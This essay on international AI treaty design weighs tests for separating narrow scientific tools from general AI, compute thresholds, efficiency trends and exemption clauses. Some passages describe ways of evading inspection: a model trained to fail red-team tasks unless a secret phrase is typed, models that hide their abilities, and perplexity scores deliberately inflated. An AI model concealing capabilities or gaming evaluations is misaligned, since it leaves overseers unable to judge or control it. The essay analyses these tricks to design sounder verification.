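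The test has survived the AI Act's first big revision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, postponed many duties for high-risk systems and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The rules on general-purpose models remain in place, according to DLA Piper (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Treaty drafters may soon see how companies argue about generality when money depends on the answer.

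The Commission has said that it may use benchmarks in future, and researchers have designed a way to do so. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's science service, divides generality into four cognitive domains: attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Examiners would rate test questions by how much of each ability they demand, find the level at which the model starts to fail in each domain, and combine the four results into one score.

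A protein predictor would score close to zero on most of these, and a modern chatbot would do well on all four. For models in between, the result depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Suppose one model scores 5 out of 10 in every domain, and another scores 10 in two domains and 0 in the others. A plain average treats them as equally general. A rule that used only the lowest score would class the second model as completely narrow, which would give developers a good reason to leave one domain untrained. A treaty would also need to test for abilities outside the four domains, such as carrying out long plans in the real world.

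### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre would regulate AI by its combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and an appendix to *Keep the Future Human* defines when each is "strong". A system has strong autonomy if it can take complex, many-step actions in the real world without much human oversight, or could easily be made to. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

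These definitions sort familiar systems sensibly. AlphaFold is strong in intelligence only, and self-driving cars are autonomous without being general. GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre does not count it as autonomous or expert. A developer needs no permission to train a system that is strong in one property. If the system is strong in two, the developer must register the training run with a national authority, and if it is strong in all three, the developer must get a safety plan approved before training. Models over a very high compute limit are prohibited until states agree otherwise.

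If a treaty bans only systems that are strong in all three properties, a company can qualify for the exemption by removing or hiding just one, and autonomy is the easiest to hide. The ability to take actions depends partly on the software around a model, so a company could train a general model to expert level, leave out the tools that let it act and describe it as a passive adviser. Aguirre's wording about what someone could "easily" make a system do is meant to prevent this, but it helps only if inspectors try to make the model act, and nobody has defined how hard they should try.

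A better test would use generality alone instead of the combination. Aguirre does something similar in a proposal on legal liability. It gives makers of narrow AI a safe harbour from strict liability if their system has a fixed and quite limited scope that they designed and trained it for. The developer would write a safety case, a documented argument that the system qualifies, and an agency or approved auditor would assess it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best.

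The generality definition still leaves room for dispute. It has two elements, a wide scope and the ability to perform tasks for which nobody trained the model. A rich laboratory could deliberately train a model for thousands of tasks, then argue that it lacks the second element, even though its scope is plainly wide. The definition also conflicts with the European test. Aguirre lists image generators as systems without strong generality, whereas the Commission presumes that a large text-to-image model is general-purpose.

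Another of Aguirre's examples leaves unclear whether "generality" refers to a learning method or to the networks it produces. He counts MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and dozens of video games, as strong in generality. The learning method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. A treaty meant to permit narrow tools and restrict general methods has to test the method and the trained networks separately.

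### Tests for a research project

In an online discussion of MIRI's draft agreement, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, suggested a list of tests, thinking mainly about methods. He wanted a category that would capture most research toward AGI without banning much else. Although he called his suggestions "bad ideas to spur better ideas", they are more concrete than most of what the treaty literature offers. Someone replying for the drafters admitted that they had no good answers yet about the details of their article on restricted research.

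One suggestion is that researchers should declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact or driving a car, and not a very broad or mixed one, such as predicting text. An inspector would compare the declared task with the training data and scoring rule. ChatGPT would fail, as it should. A coding assistant might pass, because "write a program that satisfies these tests" sounds specific even though the programs can be about anything. So might a model whose declared task is to complete the written records of chemistry experiments, which is still predicting text. The rule would also exclude researchers who study learning itself and have no application to declare, and MIRI would presumably want that.

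Benson-Tilsen also suggested lesion experiments, a term from brain science, where researchers learn what a region does by seeing which abilities are lost when it is damaged. Developers would remove a system's domain knowledge and show that the system then stops working. They could do this by retraining it without the relevant data or by disabling part of the finished network. AlphaFold relies heavily on comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives, so removing that information should badly reduce its accuracy.

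This experiment alone can't show that a system is narrow. A chatbot retrained without any chemistry data might also become poor at chemistry, but it would still be general. Inspectors would therefore also have to measure which abilities remain, and a narrow system should have almost none. The experiment could also lead to a wrongful ban on a tool that gets most of its power from ordinary statistics and would work about as well on different data. It is also expensive, since retraining a large model without part of its data can cost nearly as much as training it the first time.

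A third idea is to ban a system if other researchers can copy it into another domain and it works well there. The result depends on what they copy. If they copy the trained weights, a protein predictor passes easily, because it cannot do anything with a legal contract or a chess position. If they copy the method, the test would ban nearly all modern AI. Many current systems share a network design called the transformer, which works on text, images, sound and molecules, so a protein tool that used it would fail because of what the design can do in other domains. The copying test makes more sense as a limit on new methods. If a laboratory invents a training trick for protein models and the same trick greatly improves chatbots, that is a reason for the treaty to restrict publication of the trick, even though the protein model itself is harmless.

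Benson-Tilsen's red-team test seems the most useful for finished tools. A red team is a group that tries to make a system do what it is not meant to do. If the team could get a supposed chemistry tool to perform certain listed tasks, the treaty would ban the tool. The list might include debugging a program or planning a trip. The team would need access to the model without its filters, and some budget for retraining it.

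Sampling gives this test some statistical backing. If the team draws 300 tasks at random from a very large pool and the tool fails them all, inspectors can be fairly confident that it can do less than 1 per cent of the pool. A tool that could do 1 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of failing all 300. The calculation assumes that the team got the tool to perform as well as it can, but a developer may have trained the model to fail unless someone types a secret phrase. So although a red team can prove that a model is general, it can never quite prove that one is narrow. The test could also lead to a wrongful ban on a tool that performed one listed task by accident, though a sensible rule would ignore a few isolated successes.

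The remaining suggestions are weaker. One is to make researchers explain why their project is promising, in terms that sound specific to their domain. A biologist could say that a new design exploits the symmetry of certain proteins, while an honest AI researcher would have to say that it learns faster on everything. But a dishonest researcher could use a good chatbot to write an explanation that would satisfy the examiners. Benson-Tilsen also mentioned banning searches through "very algorithmically rich spaces", meaning automated searches through huge numbers of possible programs. Such a search might find a better way to train AI or a faster way to compare genomes, and an inspector would have trouble forbidding searches for the first while allowing searches for the second.

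### Restricting the training data

Inspectors could test for narrowness by examining a model's training data rather than its capabilities. Yudkowsky's 2023 exception would have worked partly this way, since it covered AI trained solely on biology problems, without text from the internet. Inspectors would check that the developer had used no other data. This approach is appealing because a network cannot learn about things that don't appear in its training data in any form.

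There are two ways to write such a rule, and one is better than the other. One way is to start with a general collection of data and remove the dangerous parts. For example, a company might train a general model on almost everything except material about cyberattacks, so that the model doesn't learn to hack.

The model might learn to hack fairly well anyway. Hacking is largely programming and problem-solving, and the remaining data would contain plenty of both. Some attack material would probably get through the filter too. Even a perfect filter would not make the model narrow, because the training data would still cover every other subject.

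The other kind of rule lists the training data a developer may use and excludes everything else. A model trained only on protein sequences and structures could not learn to write a persuasive letter. This kind of rule works well when scientific data look nothing like language, but much less well for biology in general, because a model trained on every biology paper would also learn English, statistics and a good deal about how people argue. A drafter would have to choose between allowing the papers, which lets in a fairly general model, and forbidding them, which bans any tool that reads the scientific literature.

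Some tools for human enhancement would run into the same problem. Researchers who decode speech from electrodes in the brain commonly use a language model to turn noisy signals into likely sentences. Under a rule against general text, they would have to drop the language model or ask for special permission.

A list of permitted data can also let the wrong systems through. MuZero learned from games it played against itself, so there was no outside dataset for an inspector to check, and a laboratory could use the same approach in a much richer simulation. A company might also ask an existing chatbot to write millions of chemistry problems with detailed solutions. The data would all be about chemistry, but a model trained on them could pick up much of the chatbot's general reasoning. The rule would have to cover where data came from as well as what they are about.

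### Predicting text

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The model reads the text one word at a time and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The calculation multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually appeared, takes the nth root of the product, and divides one by the result.

If a model gives the correct words in a four-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

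Perplexity bears on generality because ordinary text covers all kinds of subjects. A model needs some chemistry to predict the next word in a chemistry lesson and some law to predict the next word in a contract. Low perplexity on a wide mixture of new writing is therefore decent evidence of broad knowledge. A single number is also much easier to put in a treaty than a thousand tasks.

A drafter could turn this into a test by exempting only models that predict general text badly. An inspector would measure each model's perplexity on text outside its training data and compare it with a threshold in the treaty.

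Some capable models would pass as narrow if the test measured text prediction. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, can make a model far better at getting things done without making it better at predicting text.

Developers could also game the test, because they would want a bad score and could easily produce one. Suppose a model gives every correct word a probability of 90 per cent, for a perplexity of about 1.1. Its developer could add a final step that flattens the probabilities, so that the correct word gets 2 per cent and every other word gets less, which raises the perplexity to 50. If the program always chooses the most likely word, it will still write exactly the same text. An inspector with full access to the model could find and reverse such a crude change, but cleverer ones would be harder to spot.

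Even honest developers could get different results from equally good models. Real models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. Another might split the word into two tokens and give each a probability of 1/4. The probability of the whole word is still 1/16, but the perplexity is now 4. Inspectors would have to adjust for the length of the text, which is easy enough once the treaty specifies a method.

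A perplexity test would also miss any system that does not use text. A robot controller and a weather model would both pass, as they probably should, but so would a general agent that learned entirely in simulation. The test might also ban a translation program or a tool that summarises patients' notes, however limited its use, because such tools need to predict language well.

### Using several tests together

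A treaty could require a declared task, a list of permitted data and a red-team examination, and exempt only tools that passed all three tests. Combining tests would let through fewer general systems but wrongly fail more harmless tools. If two independent tests each let through 10 per cent of general systems, only 1 per cent would pass both. If each wrongly failed 20 per cent of harmless tools, 36 per cent would fail at least one. In practice, more than 1 per cent of general systems would probably get through, because a company that wanted to cheat would design its model to pass both tests.

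Combining the declaration, the data rule and the red team still looks like the best starting point, mostly for scientific tools that do not need language. The declaration records the tool's purpose, the data rule makes broad competence unlikely, and the red team checks for it anyway. Tools that read or write general text would need individual judgement. A program that only designs better training methods would pass any test of narrowness, so the exemption still has to exclude AI research by name.

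| Test | What an inspector measures | Wrongly permits | Wrongly bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting uses or functions | Number of tasks or functions offered | A chatbot described as having one function | A protein tool whose task opponents split into hundreds |
| The European Commission's indicator | Training compute and type of output | Small but capable models; general agents without language | Large single-purpose language tools, unless officials make an exception |
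| Aguirre's three properties | Autonomy, breadth and skill compared with experts | An expert general model presented as passive | Few tools, except those over the compute limit |
| Declared task | Match between the stated task and the training | A coding assistant | Basic research without an application |
| Removal experiment | Abilities lost and abilities left | A general model, if nobody checks what is left | Tools built on widely useful statistics |
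| Copying to another domain | Performance of the weights or method elsewhere | A system whose general method needs slight adaptation | Almost any modern network, if the test covers methods |
| Red-team tasks | Success at listed tasks outside the domain | A model that hides its abilities | A tool with a few accidental skills |
| Domain-specific reasons | The written case for the project | Anything with a well-written application | Honest work whose value is hard to explain |
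| Permitted training data | Content and origin of the data | Systems trained in rich simulations or on a chatbot's output | Literature tools and some speech decoders |
| Perplexity on general text | Probabilities given to fresh writing | Models with disguised scores; agents that do not use text | Translators and medical summarisers |

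## Setting compute limits for permitted tools

A red team can only test a finished model, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. This is the main reason treaty drafters fall back on training compute, which a developer can calculate before training starts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that limits on capabilities would be better, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

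Researchers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text by fitting formulas called scaling laws to small training runs. Forecasting the model's real abilities is much harder, because researchers can't tell from a good text-prediction score whether a model could design a virus or improve an AI. To use the formulas, they also have to assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

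Compute is fairly easy to estimate. For most language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a DNA model with 40 billion weights, which they trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the team could have done this sum before renting a single chip.

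Developers and inspectors can still disagree about the total. The formula leaves out some of the work, such as comparing distant parts of a long input. Chips can also save time by calculating with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, so a developer can't lower the count by using less precise numbers.

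### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP without supervision, requires supervision for those up to 10^24 and prohibits larger ones unless the technical body grants an exemption. The developer of a supervised run must report it in advance, hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data and get approval before starting. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the draft prohibits any further training run above 10^23 FLOP.

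Nobody knows how much compute it would take to build ASI, so the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is partly a guess. MIRI calls it a gamble that this is too little to build ASI with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. The ceiling is slightly below what some near-frontier models needed in 2025, and a training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling.

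MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. This is a decent argument for caution, at least for readers who already believe the danger is real. It doesn't help much in choosing a number, because it would support a ceiling of 10^23 just as well.

The reasons for the other limits are more practical. Hobbyists are unlikely to reach 10^22 FLOP by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far looked harmless. By supervising training in the band above that limit, the technical body would also see whether algorithms were still improving despite the ban on research. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 older models that had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so states cannot realistically stop people from running them, but they can try to prevent large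 modifications.

The limits also have to fit the number of chips that people may own without supervision. The draft allows up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI data centres, or their equivalent. Each H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them can do

16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

At full capacity, the chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7 days, 10^23 in 73 days and 10^24 in two years. Training runs rarely use chips fully, and at half capacity these times would double. Scher and colleagues also get 7 days for 10^22 and two years for 10^24, but they assume half capacity and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

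Someone with about $500,000 worth of chips could enter the supervised band within a week or two without any inspector nearby, but would need years to reach the ceiling. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in 12 days, so the ceiling is only as effective as the search for hidden chips.

The limit on further training restricts some models much more than others. By the same formula, 10^23 FLOP would let the Evo 2 team train their large model on about 420 billion more tokens, less than 5 per cent of what it has already been trained on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token, so the same compute would cover more than 3 trillion tokens, which could change the model a great deal. The technical body could refuse to approve such a run, since any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, but the limit alone would not prevent it.

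### How quickly the limits weaken

A fixed limit becomes more permissive as developers learn to get more from the same compute. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a result that takes C operations today will take C/g^t after t years. A run of 10^22 FLOP then matches today's run of 10^24 when g^t = 100, or

t = ln 100 / ln g

This takes about 4.2 years if g is 3 and about 1.1 years if g is 60. Both rates come from published estimates, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites them as the two ends of the range.

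Faster improvement is a problem for the chip limit as well as the training limits. Scher and colleagues point out that if improvement is 3-fold a year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks by two-thirds each year. A limit of sixteen chips would fall to five after one year and to fewer than two after two. *The Closing Window* describes the end point, where a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute no longer work.

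The 3-fold estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated how much less compute a developer needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance, counting only pre-training, the main stage of training before post-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed halved about every 8.4 months, which works out at a 2.7-fold reduction a year.

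The 60-fold estimate comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), which covers models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher scored the models on an index of ten benchmarks covering skills such as answering science questions and using software tools. For each level of the index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then drew a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The weighted average of these rates was 57-fold a year, rounded to 60, but the median was 16-fold.

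The two estimates differ so much partly because Scher's scores include the benefits of post-training, which had become far more important by 2025. Scher also measured "catch-up", which is how quickly others can cheaply reproduce what a leading laboratory has already achieved. They can learn from its methods and train on its model's output. Newer models' scores also benefited from reasoning at length before answering, but the compute figures left out the compute used for that reasoning.

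Scher's trend lines are also fragile. Most are fitted to eight models or fewer, and the yearly improvement ranges from about 2-fold at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced most of the result. Scher removed both and still got 44-fold, with the same median. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the rate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the commenter's forecast for the following year implied an improvement of about 13-fold, not far from Scher's forecast of 20-fold, which had a range of 2 to 200.

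Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and settles on about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. Tenfold seems sensible for planning, though Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Years until 10^22 FLOP matches today's 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 |
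| 16-fold | Scher's median | 1.7 |
| 20-fold | Scher's overall guess | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 |

A treaty that restricted research would presumably slow algorithmic progress, but it might not prevent a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at 3-fold a year. Progress would also continue before the treaty took effect, which MIRI imagines happening after one or two years. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then do what takes between 10^25 and 10^26 today.

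Efficiency gains from better algorithms may be smaller at small scales. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If other improvements behave like this, a treaty that kept training runs small would also deny developers much of the benefit of better algorithms. But the experiment used tiny models, so extrapolating its result to 10^22 FLOP is very uncertain.

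A single limit also lets some laboratories build more capable systems than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. A limit that is safe for an average laboratory might therefore be too high for the most efficient one.

The catch-up rates measure how fast others reach a level that somebody has already reached, so they are weaker evidence about ASI than they seem. If the treaty stops the leaders, the followers can catch up only with the last models built before the halt. Going further would take new methods or more compute. Cheap copies of today's best models could still be a problem. MIRI worries that if many people had an AI that could do AI research, states would find it much harder to enforce a ban on that research.

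### Scientific models under the limits

Few scientific tools come near the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Only a small share had compute figures, which ranged from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data limits these models more than a lack of compute. About a fifth of them are existing models trained further for a particular job, so the limit on further training matters to biologists too.

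The exceptions are mostly large models that learn from DNA or protein sequences the way a chatbot learns from text. Brixi and colleagues' Evo 2 can predict which mutations are likely to cause disease, including mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Training its large version took more than twice the compute the ceiling allows. Basecamp Research, a company that develops gene therapies, reports using 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP to train the largest of its EDEN models.

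For two other well-known models, ESM3 and AlphaFold, the only figures come from a rough comparison with Evo 2. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2 at about twice the compute of ESM3, a protein model, and about 150 times that of AlphaFold. This would place ESM3 at 1.1 × 10^24, barely over the ceiling, and AlphaFold at 1.5 × 10^22, barely inside the supervised band. The AlphaFold figure is especially uncertain because the model has had several versions. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts xTrimoPGLM-100B, another protein model, at about 6 × 10^23.

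The table compares these models with general ones and shows what the draft would require of anyone who wanted to train an equivalent after the agreement took effect.

| Model | Kind | Training compute (FLOP) | Under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Protein structure | About 1.5 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Evo 2, small version | DNA | 1.0 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
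| gpt-oss-20b | General | 5.5 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | General | 7.8 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3 | Proteins | About 1.1 × 10^24 | Probably needs an exemption |
| EDEN, largest version | DNA | 1.95 × 10^24 | Needs an exemption |
| Evo 2, large version | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Needs an exemption |
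| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | General | 3.8 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 4.9 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

ESM3 is so close to the ceiling that the method of counting compute could decide which side it falls on. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that the largest EDEN model has 28 billion weights and was trained on 9.7 trillion DNA letters. By the simple formula, that is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost a fifth less than the company's own figure. EDEN would need an exemption by either count, but a similar difference could change the result for ESM3.

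General and scientific models overlap in compute in the table, so no ceiling could separate them. The general models at this scale are also useful. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in 2025, did better than a model the company had trained about seven months earlier with about ten times the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was a strong general model when it came out in September 2025. If either Scher's forecast or the commenter's was right, a developer could match it a year later with 2 or 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to train the large Evo 2.

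An exemption that only raised the ceiling to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for biology would allow enough compute to train a very capable general model. Inspectors couldn't tell a biology model from a general one by its network design, because the EDEN team found that the transformer used in chatbots also learned biology best. A list of permitted training data would do more to keep a model like Evo 2 narrow than any limit on its compute.

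If the parties lowered the ceiling as efficiency improves, more of these tools would need an exemption. Dividing it by three each year would bring it to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, and a new xTrimoPGLM-100B would then need an exemption. Dividing it by ten each year would bring it to 10^22, and a new AlphaFold would need one too. Some scientific models will need less compute as methods improve, but the largest ones have been using more. Epoch AI found that training compute had recently been rising almost 4-fold a year for the leading protein language models and about 2-fold a year for specialised models like AlphaFold.

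The draft makes it difficult to keep lowering the compute limits. The head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change expires after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. A treaty could instead lower the limits on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to stop. That would wrongly ban more tools if progress turned out to be slow, so the treaty would need a quick way to exempt them.

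### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. This can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual way of counting compute includes only the student's training and leaves out the teacher's.

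MIRI's draft would let people keep using models that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so developers would still have plenty of models whose output they could use to train new ones. Inspectors would see the training data for runs in the supervised band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could refuse a run that relied on a chatbot's output, but nobody would check the data for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

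A drafter could narrow this gap by adding the operations the teacher uses to generate training data to the student's total. Producing a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. Generating a trillion tokens with gpt-oss-120b would therefore take about 10^22 operations, which alone would bring the student under supervision. The rule would work well for a company that generated its own data, but not for one that downloaded it and claimed not to know its source.

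A distilled model doesn't normally become better than the model it learns from, so distillation by itself is not a route to ASI. But it can spread the abilities of existing models to people with little compute, which makes the treaty harder to enforce.

### Spending more on each answer

Limits on training also don't stop developers from letting a reasoning model work longer on each answer, writing out intermediate steps and correcting some of its mistakes. *The Inference Gap* argues that developers can reach frontier-level capabilities by combining a training run below the threshold with heavy inference.

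*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, tested how far generating more tokens can make up for less training compute. The study grouped public test results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens for the whole test, and those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

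Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much inference compute. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14. Both numbers fall within an earlier estimate of a 10-fold to 100-fold increase in inference, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

More important for a treaty, using more tokens seems to make up for less training only up to a point. Scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and models with more training did better at any given number. Ruiloba Portilla also compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which had about nine times as much training compute. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. The smaller one gained more on an easier test of customer-service tasks. Giving a small model more tokens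 is therefore a weaker substitute for using a larger model on hard problems, which are the ones that matter for ASI.

This evidence suggests that heavy inference might make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^25, but probably not like one trained with 10^27. The evidence comes from a small set of public results, mostly on mathematics and science, and many of the training figures are estimates. The study also leaves out a common technique, in which a model makes many attempts and a program picks the best. The number of tokens that models can use productively has also generally been growing.

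Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about inference as a source of training data. A developer could let a model work for a long time on difficult problems, keep the best answers, and train a new model of similar size to produce answers of that quality straight away. The developer could then repeat the process with the new model on harder problems. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved in a similar way by playing against itself. Unlike ordinary distillation, this process could produce a model better than any that existed before. The study found no direct evidence that laboratories had made it work for general models, but generating the data is becoming much cheaper. The cost of running one large set of benchmarks at a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of about 73 a year.

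Counting the operations used to make the data would help here too. A general cap on inference would be harder to justify, because some narrow tools also benefit from extra inference. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to generate many DNA sequences and other models to score them, then used the scores to control which stretches of the DNA would be accessible inside a cell. Their control was precise enough to spell out short messages in Morse code. A drafter who prefers not to cap inference could lower the training ceiling 10-fold to compensate, but a new model trained with as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B would then need an exemption from the first day.

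## Wording the permission and deciding who grants it

Wherever the parties set the ceiling, some useful tools will exceed it, so the treaty needs a clause that permits them. A drafter can exempt a whole purpose, list the permitted applications, list the permitted methods, or require a licence for each project. The choice affects how long scientists wait for permission and how many general systems the clause also permits.

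### Four forms of permission

An exemption based on purpose might read, "This treaty does not apply to AI for medical research." Developers would not have to wait for approval, because they would decide for themselves whether they qualify. That would probably also let through more general-purpose systems than any other form of exemption. A company that trains a general model and sells it to hospitals could sincerely claim the exemption, and officials might not hear of the model until it was finished. Courts can judge a person's purpose, as they do in murder trials, but only after the person has acted.

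A closed list permits only the applications it names, such as predicting protein structures or forecasting the weather. Listed work can start at once. The number of general systems that qualify depends mostly on the broadest entry. "Protein structure prediction" is hard to interpret broadly, but "drug discovery" could cover a model that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code. Scientists whose idea isn't on the list might wait years for an amendment. For example, a list written in 2015 would probably not have mentioned DNA models like Evo 2.

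A list of permitted methods restricts how developers train a model but not what they make, so it keeps new algorithms out of use but does little to keep models narrow. The transformer would certainly be on the list, and a developer can use it to build a protein model or a chatbot. Anyone with a new technique, including biologists, has to wait for it to be added. Such a list makes sense only alongside a limit on compute.

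Under a licensing system, officials examine each project before it starts. Sanders and Casar want something similar in the United States, with "model review processes" at a new federal regulator. Licensing should let through the fewest general systems, as long as the officials are competent and free to refuse, but every applicant has to wait. If 300 projects need review each year and each takes two examiners three weeks, the work comes to 1,800 examiner-weeks, or about 40 full-time examiners, which a treaty organisation could easily afford. Disagreements between governments would probably cause longer delays than a shortage of staff.

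In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers having researchers register their plans in advance and using software to screen the plans, which could be much faster than the ethics boards and drug regulators that review medical studies. Registration would also remove excuses, since a later violation would be either the officials' mistake or deliberate evasion. But faster screening would not make the effects of research easier to predict, which Scher concedes is inherently difficult.

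### Large training runs in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft combines all these forms. Under Article IV(4), the technical body may authorise exemptions for medical technology, driverless cars, safety evaluations and any other activity "deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads the body. An exemption can allow a training run above the ceiling under the body's oversight, or give runs in the supervised band a presumption of approval.

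The last item in this list of applications makes the named fields almost irrelevant. If states argue over whether a device that decodes speech from the brain is medical technology, the Director-General can deem it safe. The test is therefore one official's opinion, and the draft gives no criteria for it. The draft also sets no maximum size for an exempted run, no expiry date, no deadline for a decision and no duty to give reasons. It exempts an "activity", which does little to specify what the resulting model may be able to do. A tighter clause would exempt a named model for a named use, up to a stated amount of compute and until a stated date.

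Article IV(5) adds the technique whitelist, which applies to every run above the supervision limit. The draft defines training methods broadly, including network designs, ways of splitting text into tokens, data selection and reinforcement learning algorithms, but not prompting. The whitelist has no exception for exempted projects, so a medical project permitted to exceed the ceiling would still have to use approved techniques.

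Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a supervised run as evidence that someone had done restricted research. That is reasonable if the method improves chatbots, but it is hard on a biologist who has designed part of a network around the symmetry of certain molecules. Scher's later paper describes a gentler check, in which reviewers confirm that each method is already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, so the biologist's design might pass. But the most convincing way to show its irrelevance would be to try it in a language model, which is the kind of experiment the treaty restricts. The technical body would have to run such experiments itself and keep any successes secret.

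The whitelist also misses a lot of early research. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of the innovations took about 10^21 FLOP or less to develop. Supervision begins at 10^22 FLOP, ten times that amount. Below that limit, the draft relies on its restrictions on research.

### Research in MIRI's draft

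Article VIII(1) restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. It does not restrict research on specific applications, "such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, or industrial automation", if the work does not advance "general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels".

"Scientific discovery" is a strange example of a specific application. It covers every science, including computer science, and a laboratory trying to build a general AI scientist could describe its goal in exactly these words. The condition about general capabilities therefore has to exclude everything dangerous, but the draft provides no test for it.

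How much the exemption permits depends on what "advance" means. A new model that writes tolerable English has some general ability, which might be an advance over the developer's own previous model but not over the best existing chatbot. The lenient reading, which compares new models with the best one from before the halt, would let developers build as many general models as they liked within the compute limits, so long as none beat it. If the comparison is with the developer's previous model, even adding a few textbooks to a chemistry model's training data could be a violation.

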